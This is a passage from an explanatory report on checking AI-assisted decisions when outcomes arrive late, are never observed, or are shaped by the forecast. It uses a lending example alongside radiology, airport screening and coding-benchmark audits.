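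| Later definitive test, such as a biopsy | Days or weeks | High per case | People usually order it only for suspicious cases |
| Blinded expert panel | Days or weeks | High, with several experts per case | Experts disagree, or share a mistake |
| Seeded case with a known answer | Immediate | Moderate, since someone must make and replace the cases | The cases may be easier than real ones |

A definitive test can only establish a fact that already exists. The lender can ring an employer and get a firm answer that afternoon on whether a payslip is genuine, but the call can't establish whether the borrower will repay.

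An expert panel is useful when no such test exists, but its verdict may be less solid than it looks. For the dog X-rays, Fogliato and colleagues used labels from 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined each image independently. They counted a finding as present if at least half had seen it. To measure how well such experts agree, statisticians use kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

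$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} .$$

The radiologists' kappa was 0.44, which is weak on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so two readers who each marked 7% at random would agree 87% of the time. A kappa of 0.44 then corresponds to agreement on about 93% of findings, mostly because readers so often say "absent". Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose images on which experts disagreed, so ordinary X-rays should give a higher kappa. But reliable answers matter most in hard cases, and a panel should record its vote as well as its verdict, because a finding that six of eleven experts saw is poor grounds for telling a radiologist that they were wrong.

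The panel also has to work without seeing the AI's answer. Ewals and colleagues judged that all 17 studies in their review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and a common reason was that the people who set the correct answer already knew the results under test. In an extreme case, the researchers counted every nodule found by the radiologists, the AI or both as real, so a radiologist who accepted a false alarm from the AI would get credit for finding a nodule. The radiologists' detection rate appeared to rise from 34.2% without AI to 88.4% with it.

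### Seeded cases in airport screening

Airport security has very few natural outcomes, because real bombs are extremely rare and nobody hears about a weapon that got through unnoticed. People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat had been inserted. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

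*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million seeded images and 728 screeners. The target was to insert a threat image into 2.9% of bag scans.

They first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability $r$, then making it $k$ times as long gives

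$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

so doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The airport's data followed this formula closely. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. At a rate of 2.9%, a screener has to inspect about 3,200 bags to see that many. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 159 images. By the last six months it took 324, because most screeners were finding nearly all the seeded threats and their scores no longer differed much.

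Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose score on seeded images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the seeded threats than of the real items. The seeded scores therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they are badly calibrated as estimates of real detection rates. An airport that assumed a 90% score meant screeners stop 90% of weapons would be too confident.

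One possible reason is that some seeded images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found visible flaws in about one in six. In one image, a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that without such misaligned threats, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of seeded threats instead of 11.7%. If the two airports are similar, fake-looking images explain only a small part of the gap between seeded and covert tests.

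The evidence that seeded images improve detection is weaker. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but a screener could still see the same gun many times. The study also had no comparison group working without seeded images. The data contained no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button more readily would have scored higher without being any better at telling threats from harmless objects.

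The lender could use the method to test whether officers notice forged payslips or mistyped incomes. It could insert a few invented applications, tell the officer the answer straight after each decision, and cancel any approved loan before money moved. Officers would then get immediate feedback, which most of the experiments on AI advice provided but real loans can't. The method would not help check the 4% default forecast, because the lender would choose how many of the invented applicants were bad risks.

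### Written work and code

A loan eventually succeeds or fails, but much of what people now produce with AI has no such clear outcome. If the lender uses a language model to draft letters explaining refusals, a misleading letter may never bring a complaint. If its programmers use one to write software, a bug may go unnoticed for years. In both cases the lender has to produce the label itself.

Experts can judge a whole letter or program, including faults nobody thought to put on a checklist. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree, so two of them should grade some of the same work. For code, the lender can also count reverts (changes that programmers later undo) and reported defects. These records cost little to collect, but they arrive late and can be misleading. A programmer may undo a sound change because plans changed, and heavily used code gets more bug reports than equally bad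 code that few people run.

A second language model can grade thousands of letters in an afternoon, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Its approval would then prove as little as the agreement between Lu and Yin's participants and the model that shared their errors. The lender therefore needs experts to grade a sample of the same letters without seeing the second model's grades. The lender can also use the experts' grades to correct the second model's totals statistically.

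Overall agreement is a poor test of such a grader. Suppose experts find that 10 letters in 100 are misleading, and the grading model flags six letters, four of them correctly. It agrees with the experts on 92 letters but misses six of the ten misleading ones. A grader that passed every letter would agree on 90. Kappa is 0.46 for the grading model and 0 for the grader that passes everything. The most useful figures for the lender are the share of misleading letters that the grader catches and the share of its flags that are correct.

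Programmers often rely on automated tests, which run the code and check what it does. These tests are fast and consistent, but a faulty test can give the same wrong result every time. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and has to repair the code, and it passes only if the result satisfies tests that the model cannot see. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

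In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a working repair failed if it used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems in 2024 specifically to remove faults like these, so careful expert checking had not made the labels reliable.

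The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. The auditors picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject correct answers cause such failures, so faulty tests should be much more common among the 138 than among the other 362. If the other 362 had none, the rate for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, which is the lowest figure consistent with the audit.

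The true rate could be well above that, because solving a problem does not prove that its test is sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and saw signs that the model knew details of the published solutions from its training. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since those let wrong answers pass. The lender would have the same problem if it rechecked only the letters that its grading model had flagged.

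OpenAI's search for memorised solutions had a similar limit. One model questioned others about the benchmark, and a second judged how much they had revealed. For the strongest cases, another model checked that the questioner had not given the answer away, and people then read the examples that OpenAI published. Those checks could catch false alarms, but not memorised solutions that the judging model had missed. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since had to audit that for flaws too.

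### When the recorded outcome is not the goal

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues argue that an AI system usually predicts something that organisations happen to record, while the person using it cares about something broader. For example, a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but the system predicts default. If a careful borrower defaults because of a flood, the payment ledger shows the same thing as it would for a reckless borrower who defaulted.

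Guerdan and colleagues are mainly concerned about organisations using such labels to judge their staff. Systems that predict re-arrest often rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are re-arrested more often. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less culpable. If reviewers score those decisions by re-arrest alone, the judges seem to be ignoring good advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare system predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have overridden it partly because they were concerned with the child's immediate safety. An organisation that treats these overrides as under-reliance may press its staff to follow a system built to predict the wrong outcome.

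The objection is stronger against judging people than against correcting the system. If the system gives a defendant a 60% chance of re-arrest, re-arrest records are the right evidence for checking that estimate, whatever the judge was trying to achieve. Those records alone can't establish whether the release was a mistake. But if every failed override is excused as the pursuit of a different goal, nobody can learn from the failures.

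Writing down the reason for an override at the time helps to tell the two apart. The officer in the sample record thought the 11% forecast was too high because the borrower had returned to full-time work. That is a disagreement about the chance of default, which reviewers can test against the payment ledger over many similar cases. Another officer might refuse an applicant with a 3% forecast and write, "She could repay this only by falling behind on her rent." That officer may accept the forecast and still think the loan would do harm.

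To test that kind of judgement, the lender would need another outcome, such as whether approved borrowers missed rent or took out further loans to keep up their payments. Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing a recorded outcome with other measures of the same underlying goal. If many of the 1,410 borrowers who repaid missed rent to do so, the 94% repayment rate overstates how well the officers chose.

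## Outcomes that come late, never come, or are changed by the decision

The outcome field in the lender's record of its 3 March 2026 loan will stay blank for a year. The lender never records an outcome for the 500 applicants it refuses each month. Even a recorded outcome can mislead if the forecast helped cause it, for example by leading the lender to raise the borrower's interest rate.

### Why recent decisions look too good

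A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent within days or weeks, when the customer sees the charge and complains. Some complaints come much later, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. Insurance claims take months or years to settle, and many medical outcomes take as long to become known. In credit, the delay depends partly on the definition of default. The lender counts a loan as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late, so even a borrower who never pays can't default until about four months after taking the loan.

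Suppose the 90 defaults among one month's 1,500 loans built up like this:

| Months since approval | Defaults so far | Share of the 12-month total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 18 | 20% |
| 9 | 54 | 60% |
| 12 | 90 | 100% |

After six months, 1.2% of the loans had defaulted. The system was not cautious enough, but a manager who compared that rate with the 4% forecast would conclude that it was far too cautious. Leaving out the unfinished loans would distort the rate even more, to 100%, because a loan can default at any time but the lender can't count it as good until the twelve months are up. At a growing lender, new loans also make up a larger share of the book, which pulls the overall default rate down.

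The lender should compare loans of the same age. If January's loans had 18 defaults after six months and June's had 27 after six months, June's are doing worse, even though both figures look low beside the forecast. The lender can also project the final total from the share of defaults that normally appears by that age:

$$\text{projected defaults} = \frac{\text{defaults so far}}{\text{usual share by this age}} = \frac{27}{0.20} = 135 .$$

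That would be 9% of June's loans. The projection is rough because a count of 27 typically varies by about five by chance, which shifts the projected total by about 26. The gap between 18 and 27 could also be due to chance.

Solozobov warns that such projections also fail if the timing of outcomes changes or if early outcomes differ from late ones. If the lender started offering struggling borrowers a two-month payment holiday, defaults would come later and the six-month count would fall, even though the loans were no safer.

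### Early signs and the model's own confidence

A missed first payment is the earliest sign of trouble with a loan. Suppose 45 of the 1,500 borrowers miss theirs and 18 of those later default, while the other 72 defaults come from the 1,455 who paid on time. The default rate is then 40% among borrowers who missed the first payment, compared with about 5% among the rest.

A missed first payment is therefore a useful warning about one borrower, but a weak guide to the whole month's loans. If 60 borrowers missed the first payment the following month, a one-third rise, the lender would expect 95 defaults instead of 90. The total changes so little because four-fifths of defaults come from people who made their first payment. A bank error that bounced a batch of payments would also look like a rise in bad borrowers. The lender has to keep checking missed first payments against defaults as they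 occur.

Financial firms often watch the forecasts as well. The usual measure is the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of forecasts in each band $k$ during an earlier period, $e_k$, with the share in a recent one, $a_k$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (a_k - e_k)\,\ln\frac{a_k}{e_k} .$$

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and firms typically treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov describes that threshold as a rule of thumb without theoretical grounding. The alternative system forecast 2% for two-thirds of the lender's approved loans and 8% for the rest. If the split became half and half, the index would be only 0.12, but the system would forecast 75 defaults instead of 60.

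Some monitoring software goes further and estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a 4% forecast of default is well calibrated, a prediction of repayment will be right 96% of the time. Averaging over all cases gives an estimate without any outcomes:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i) .$$

For the lender, this gives 96%, but the true figure is 94%. The method assumes good calibration, so it can't detect when calibration has worsened. In the question-answering tests where GPT-5.6 Sol got about 82% of answers right, the method would have estimated its accuracy at about 98%. Solozobov notes that the method typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is when an organisation most needs a correct figure.

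Solozobov tested several of these substitutes, or proxies, on a public set of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple fraud model learned from the first 30 days of payments. Over the next five 30-day periods, three kinds of proxy tracked shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs and changes in its uncertainty. Solozobov altered the data in known ways to see whether the proxies would react.

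| Alteration | Periods in which the proxies reacted |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

The result of zero was certain in advance because these proxies use only the inputs and the model's outputs, and relabelling changed neither. It is still the most important result for a lender. If rents rise sharply, people with the same income and credit history may become more likely to default, while their application forms and the system's forecasts look the same as before.

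The two successes are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a reaction when the proxies' combined score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same payments without the alteration. A real bank couldn't make that comparison because it has no unaltered copy. Even without any alteration, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five periods because the confirmed labels were getting older and scarcer. In the first period with added noise, the model detected fraud just as well as it had without the noise, so the proxies were reacting to a harmless change.

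The study is a single-author preprint that proposes seven kinds of proxy but implements only three. The untested ones include disagreement between models, complaint rates and early outcomes. Some of these might reveal a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because they draw on information from outside the model. The lender can use proxies to decide where to look first, but it still needs outcomes to know whether a 4% forecast is right, so Solozobov recommends regular checks against ground truth.

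### The applicants nobody hears about again

Waiting won't show how refused applicants would have done if accepted. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied cases where human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

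The lender can't use its payment records to check a 15% default forecast for an applicant it refused, even if the forecast is far too high or far too low. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 500 refused applicants might have defaulted if given loans. The default rate among all 2,000 applicants could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% (90/2,000) to 29.5% (590/2,000).

To replace that range with a single figure, the lender has to assume something about the applicants it refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two conditions. First, among applicants with the same recorded data, refusal must be unrelated to whether they would default. Second, every type of applicant must have some chance of approval. The lender could then use the default rate of approved borrowers whose recorded data resembled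 each refused applicant's.

Both conditions are doubtful in lending. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because the employer hesitated on the telephone, a detail the application form doesn't show. Approved borrowers with similar forms would then be safer than the refused applicants, and the estimate would be too low. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and notes that several existing methods assume no such reasons exist.

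The second condition fails whenever every officer refuses the same people. If no officer has ever lent to someone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no such borrowers for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as common and proposes relying on the experts' consistency. If officers would always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender would treat that kind as a bad risk. This is reasonable when the officers are right about the obvious cases, but the lender would also record any prejudice they all share as fact.

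Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors decide whom to test. Counting untested patients as healthy makes any group that doctors test less often appear healthier than it is, and a model trained on those records will underestimate that group's risk.

### Approving some refusals at random

The lender can avoid these assumptions by lending to a few of the people it would have refused. Each month, after the officers have recorded their decisions, software picks 5% of the 500 refusals at random and approves them. These 25 borrowers represent all 500, so each one counts 20 times.

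Suppose 20% of refused applicants would default. In a typical month, five of the 25 borrowers do so. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default, the exercise costs $25,000 a month before interest income. To estimate the default rate among all $N$ applicants, the lender divides each borrower's outcome $y_i$ by the probability $\pi_i$ that the borrower would get a loan, which is 1 for the officers' approvals and 0.05 for their refusals:

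$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{approved}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{90 \times 1 + 5 \times 20}{2000} = 9.5\% .$$

One month's figure is unreliable, because a single extra default among the 25 adds 20 to the estimated total. A year of random approvals gives 300 outcomes and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{300}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The lender could then say with 95% confidence that between about 15.5% and 24.5% of the people it refuses would default. It would have spent $300,000 before interest, and it would have waited two years, since the last loans need another twelve months to mature.

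The random approvals could be worth their cost. If 20% of refused applicants would default, lending to them breaks even when each repaid loan earns $1,250, because four repaid loans then cover one $5,000 loss. If repaid loans earn more, the lender has been turning away profitable customers. The random approvals also test the system's high default forecasts, which the lender can otherwise rarely check.

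The lender has to approve every applicant the draw selects. If officers can veto a selected applicant, they will remove the ones who worry them most, and the remaining 25 will no longer represent the 500. Staff who chase late payments shouldn't know which loans came from the draw, or they may handle those borrowers differently.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied how to balance the losses from learning against its later benefits. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between applicants, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A lender opening in a new region might therefore approve more doubtful applicants in its first year than in its third. It would still need to approve a few applicants at random later, because the first-year default rate may not last.

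### Where random approval is unacceptable

Lending to learn about outcomes also harms the five borrowers who default each month, leaving them with debts they can't repay and damaged credit records. In some places the lender may also have a legal duty to refuse people who can't afford a loan. It could exclude applicants whose income plainly doesn't cover the payments, but it would then learn nothing about them.

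Other organisations have even less freedom. A court can't release a defendant at random when the judge expects an attack on a witness. A hospital can't take lung biopsies from a random sample of patients with clear scans, although it might offer some of them an extra blood test.

If cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, differences in how they decide can partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose software randomly divides 4,000 loan applications equally between two teams. The strict team approves 1,300, and 65 of those borrowers default. The lenient team approves 1,700, and 115 default. Both teams saw similar applicants, so the lenient team's 400 additional loans produced 50 additional defaults. This gives an estimated default rate of 12.5% for borderline applicants, whom one team would accept and the other would refuse. The estimate assumes that the lenient team would approve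 everyone the strict team would. If the teams disagree about who is risky, the difference in defaults also reflects applicants whom only the strict team would approve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, in a method they call contraction. The lender would take the lenient team's 1,700 loans and remove the 400 that the system rates riskiest, leaving 1,300, as many as the strict team approved. If 52 of these borrowers defaulted, compared with the strict team's 65, the system would seem to predict defaults better than the strict team, though a gap of 13 could be due to chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

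Contraction works even when officers act on information that the system lacks, unlike methods based on similar application forms. But the lender still doesn't know whether the 300 applicants whom the lenient team refused would have repaid. It therefore can't use contraction to find out what would happen if it approved 95% of applicants, and the comparison is less trustworthy if the system would have accepted many of those 300. Contraction also fails if managers send the easy files to one team.

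A lender could instead look up whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This costs little and harms nobody, but the comparison is valid only if the other loan was similar in size and price. Applicants whom every lender refused, probably the riskiest, would still be missing from the data.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. Suppose the lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher, and the larger payments push some borrowers into default. To keep the arithmetic simple, let

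$$\text{default rate} = 4\% + 0.5 \times \text{forecast} .$$

A forecast of 4% then leads to the 6% default rate that the lender observed. The lender corrects the forecast to 6% and raises its interest rates to match, and 7% of the next borrowers default. It corrects the forecast to 7%, and the default rate rises to 7.5%. The corrections get smaller each time, and the forecast approaches 8%, where it would match the default rate.

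Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the predictions fit the outcomes that follow when people act on them. Their main results give the conditions under which repeated retraining achieves it. In the lender's case, retraining succeeds because each rise in the forecast raises the default rate by only half as much. If the default rate rose by more than the forecast each time, the forecast would never catch up.

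If the lender predicted a default rate of 8%, its reliability diagram would look perfect, but 120 borrowers would default each month instead of 90. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A lender that looked only at calibration would reach 8% through a series of well-intentioned corrections.

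### A harmful model that stays accurate

In medicine, a forecast can decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

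With invented figures for 200 patients, the result might look like this:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when all had radiotherapy | Alive at six months when only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. It rises because the model had already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and without treatment even more of them do. A reviewer who checked only this measure would report that the model had improved.

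A calibration check would at least reveal a gap, because the model forecast 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But if the hospital then recalibrates the forecast to 30%, the gap disappears, and the lower figure makes withholding treatment look even more justified.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not helped anyone. It can stay well calibrated only if the hospital treats every group as it did before, or changes treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference.

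A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a helpful model because its measured performance has fallen. For example, when nobody receives preventive drugs, 20% of a high-risk group and 5% of an equally large low-risk group might have heart attacks. If a model identifies the high-risk group and doctors treat them, their rate might fall to 10%. The model's AUROC would then drop from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' heart attack rates are closer, even though using the model prevented half the heart attacks in the high-risk group.

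To interpret a change in AUROC, a reviewer has to know whom the hospital treated before it had the model. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rose, the model was | If AUROC fell, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
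| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy hospital is in the first row. It used to treat everyone, so only the patients with a poor outlook had their treatment changed. If the gap between the groups widens, those patients must be doing worse.

The table applies only when the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it as a way to check whether a model that a hospital adopted without a proper trial has caused harm. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens.

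### What to record about treatment

A hospital that records only forecasts and outcomes can't tell whether fast-growing tumours are deadlier than it thought or whether it has stopped treating them. It also needs to record each patient's treatment, whether the doctor saw the forecast before choosing it, and which treatment rule the hospital would have followed without the model. It should then compare survival in each group before and after it began using the model, as well as checking the model's accuracy.

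These entries also help when a treatment improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients have less than a 10% chance of survival, a hospital might stop offering them ECMO. If the technology later became good enough to save them, nobody would notice, because none of them would be on the machine.

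*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and separating out patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or who were treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. The hospital can do this only if it has recorded which predictions each doctor saw. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor who treats a patient against the prediction may have noticed a good sign that the model missed, so that patient's survival is weak evidence of how untreated patients with similar predictions would have fared.

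Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction can mislead, because a new drug or a change in staffing may have arrived in the same month. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test. The hospital would randomly choose which doctors could use the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

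The lender could run a similar test on its prices by recording the interest rate on every loan and charging the ordinary rate to a random half of the borrowers with a high forecast risk of default. If that half defaulted less often than the half charged the higher rate, the higher rate would be causing some of the defaults that the system appeared to predict.

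## Which cases to review, and how many

The lender can tell from its payment ledger, with almost no extra work, whether an approved borrower repaid, but many other labels take somebody's time. Suppose the system and the officer each judge whether an applicant's stated income is true, and the officer's judgement stands. A reviewer has to call the employer to find out which judgement was right. The lender can't afford 2,000 calls a month, so it has to choose which applications to check.

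A review could start with cases that look doubtful, such as complaints, overrides and cases where the system had low confidence. Calls about these are more likely to uncover errors. But an applicant who got a loan by reporting a false income won't complain, and if the system's confidence was high and the officer agreed with it, nothing else will draw attention to the file. In the question-answering tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was so high that a reviewer who checked only its low-confidence answers would have missed many of the wrong ones.

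The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that radiology departments fairly commonly monitor AI by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to look for missed findings in 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software's results differed from the radiologist's report on 5,289 of them. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed those in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and picked out 47 with a clinically relevant miss. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47.

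Topff and colleagues conclude that radiologists missed very few relevant findings, about 0.1% of all cases. But the review didn't cover the 19,815 X-rays on which the software and the report agreed. If 0.2% of those contained a missed relevant finding, there would be about 40 more misses, which is more than the whole review found.

People and an AI can agree and both be wrong. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compared radiologists' and an AI's judgements of how far 46 tumours had spread with pathology results, an independent source of truth. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 35 tumours but were both wrong on two of those. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed both errors, although the sample is too small to estimate the rate of shared errors reliably.

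Reviewing disagreements can also waste time. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the report in 546 of 650 scans, and the radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two.

### Weighting the audit

The lender can check many disagreements and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, provided it also checks some agreements and weights each group by its share of all applications. Of the 2,000 applications, the officer and the system agreed on 1,800 and disagreed on 200. Software picks 100 at random from each group, and a reviewer calls the employers.

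| | Applications | Audited | Officer's errors found | Applications each audited case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1,800 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Disagreed | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 22 | | 76 |

The estimated error rate is 76 in 2,000, or 3.8%. In general, if group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ cases and its audited error rate is $e_h$, then

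$$\text{error rate} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,e_h = 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\% .$$

Pooling the audited cases would give 22 in 200, or 11%, because disagreements make up half of the audit but only a tenth of the applications. The weights are calculated by the same rule as those for the randomly approved loans.

Nearly half of the estimated errors are in the group where everyone agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss those errors and overstate the system's error rate. Each judgement is a yes or a no, so when the officer and the system disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The officer was wrong in 20 of the 100 audited disagreements, so the system was wrong in the other 80. That is an error rate of 80%, compared with about 9.8% over all 2,000 applications.

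The weak point of this audit is the agreed group, where two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, or between 4 and 127 errors among the 1,800 applications. If the lender mainly wants the overall error rate, it should make about 150 of its 200 calls on agreed cases, although it will find nothing wrong in most of them. That split would cut the standard error from about 1.3 percentage points to 1.2. An equal split makes sense if the lender also wants to study the disagreements.

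The lender can still investigate every complaint by treating complaints as a third group, in which each case counts once, and sampling the rest at random. Every application needs some chance of selection, and reviewers must not swap a difficult case for an easier one.

### How many loans reveal a rise from 4% to 6%

One officer's 100 loans were too few to test the 4% default forecast. If the forecast were right, the expected number of defaults would be four, but there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing six or more, and six is the number expected at the true rate.

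To work out how many loans it needs, the lender must decide how often it can accept being wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm, split between alarms for too many defaults and too few (a two-sided 5% level), and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power).

With $n$ loans and a true default rate of $p$, the observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The alarm threshold must be 1.96 standard errors above 4% to keep false alarms rare. It must also be 0.84 standard errors below 6%, because a normally distributed figure exceeds that point 80% of the time. Both conditions hold when

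$$0.04 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{n}} \;=\; 0.06 - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{n}} ,$$

which gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.0384} + 0.84\sqrt{0.0564}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 850 .$$

With 850 loans, the lender expects 34 defaults under the forecast and 51 at the true rate, and it raises the alarm at 46 or more. Detecting a smaller error, such as a rise from 4% to 5%, would take far more data, about 3,200 loans.

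The lender approves 1,500 loans a month, so one month's loans are enough to test the forecast for the whole portfolio. Testing it for an officer who approves 100 loans a month would take more than eight months of loans. The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently. If a factory closes and many of its workers default together, 850 loans contain less information than the formula implies.

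Checking calibration at each level of risk takes even more cases, because each band needs its own sample. By the same formula, it takes about 400 loans to detect the rise from the forecast 8% to the actual 12% in the alternative system's riskier group. In the safer group, it takes about 1,750 to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. Testing several bands also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five well-calibrated bands, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated.

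Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how misleading a small sample can be. They simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the simulation made the model's probabilities exactly right. Even so, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from 0% to about 30% among patients with a forecast below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a forecast of 90%.

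*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. If 6% of loans default, a sample needs about 3,300 loans to include 200 defaults. *External validation of clinical prediction models* warns that even 200 events can give imprecise estimates of calibration, because precision also depends on the spread of the forecasts. Riley and colleagues therefore advise calculating the required sample size for each model and setting.

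### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

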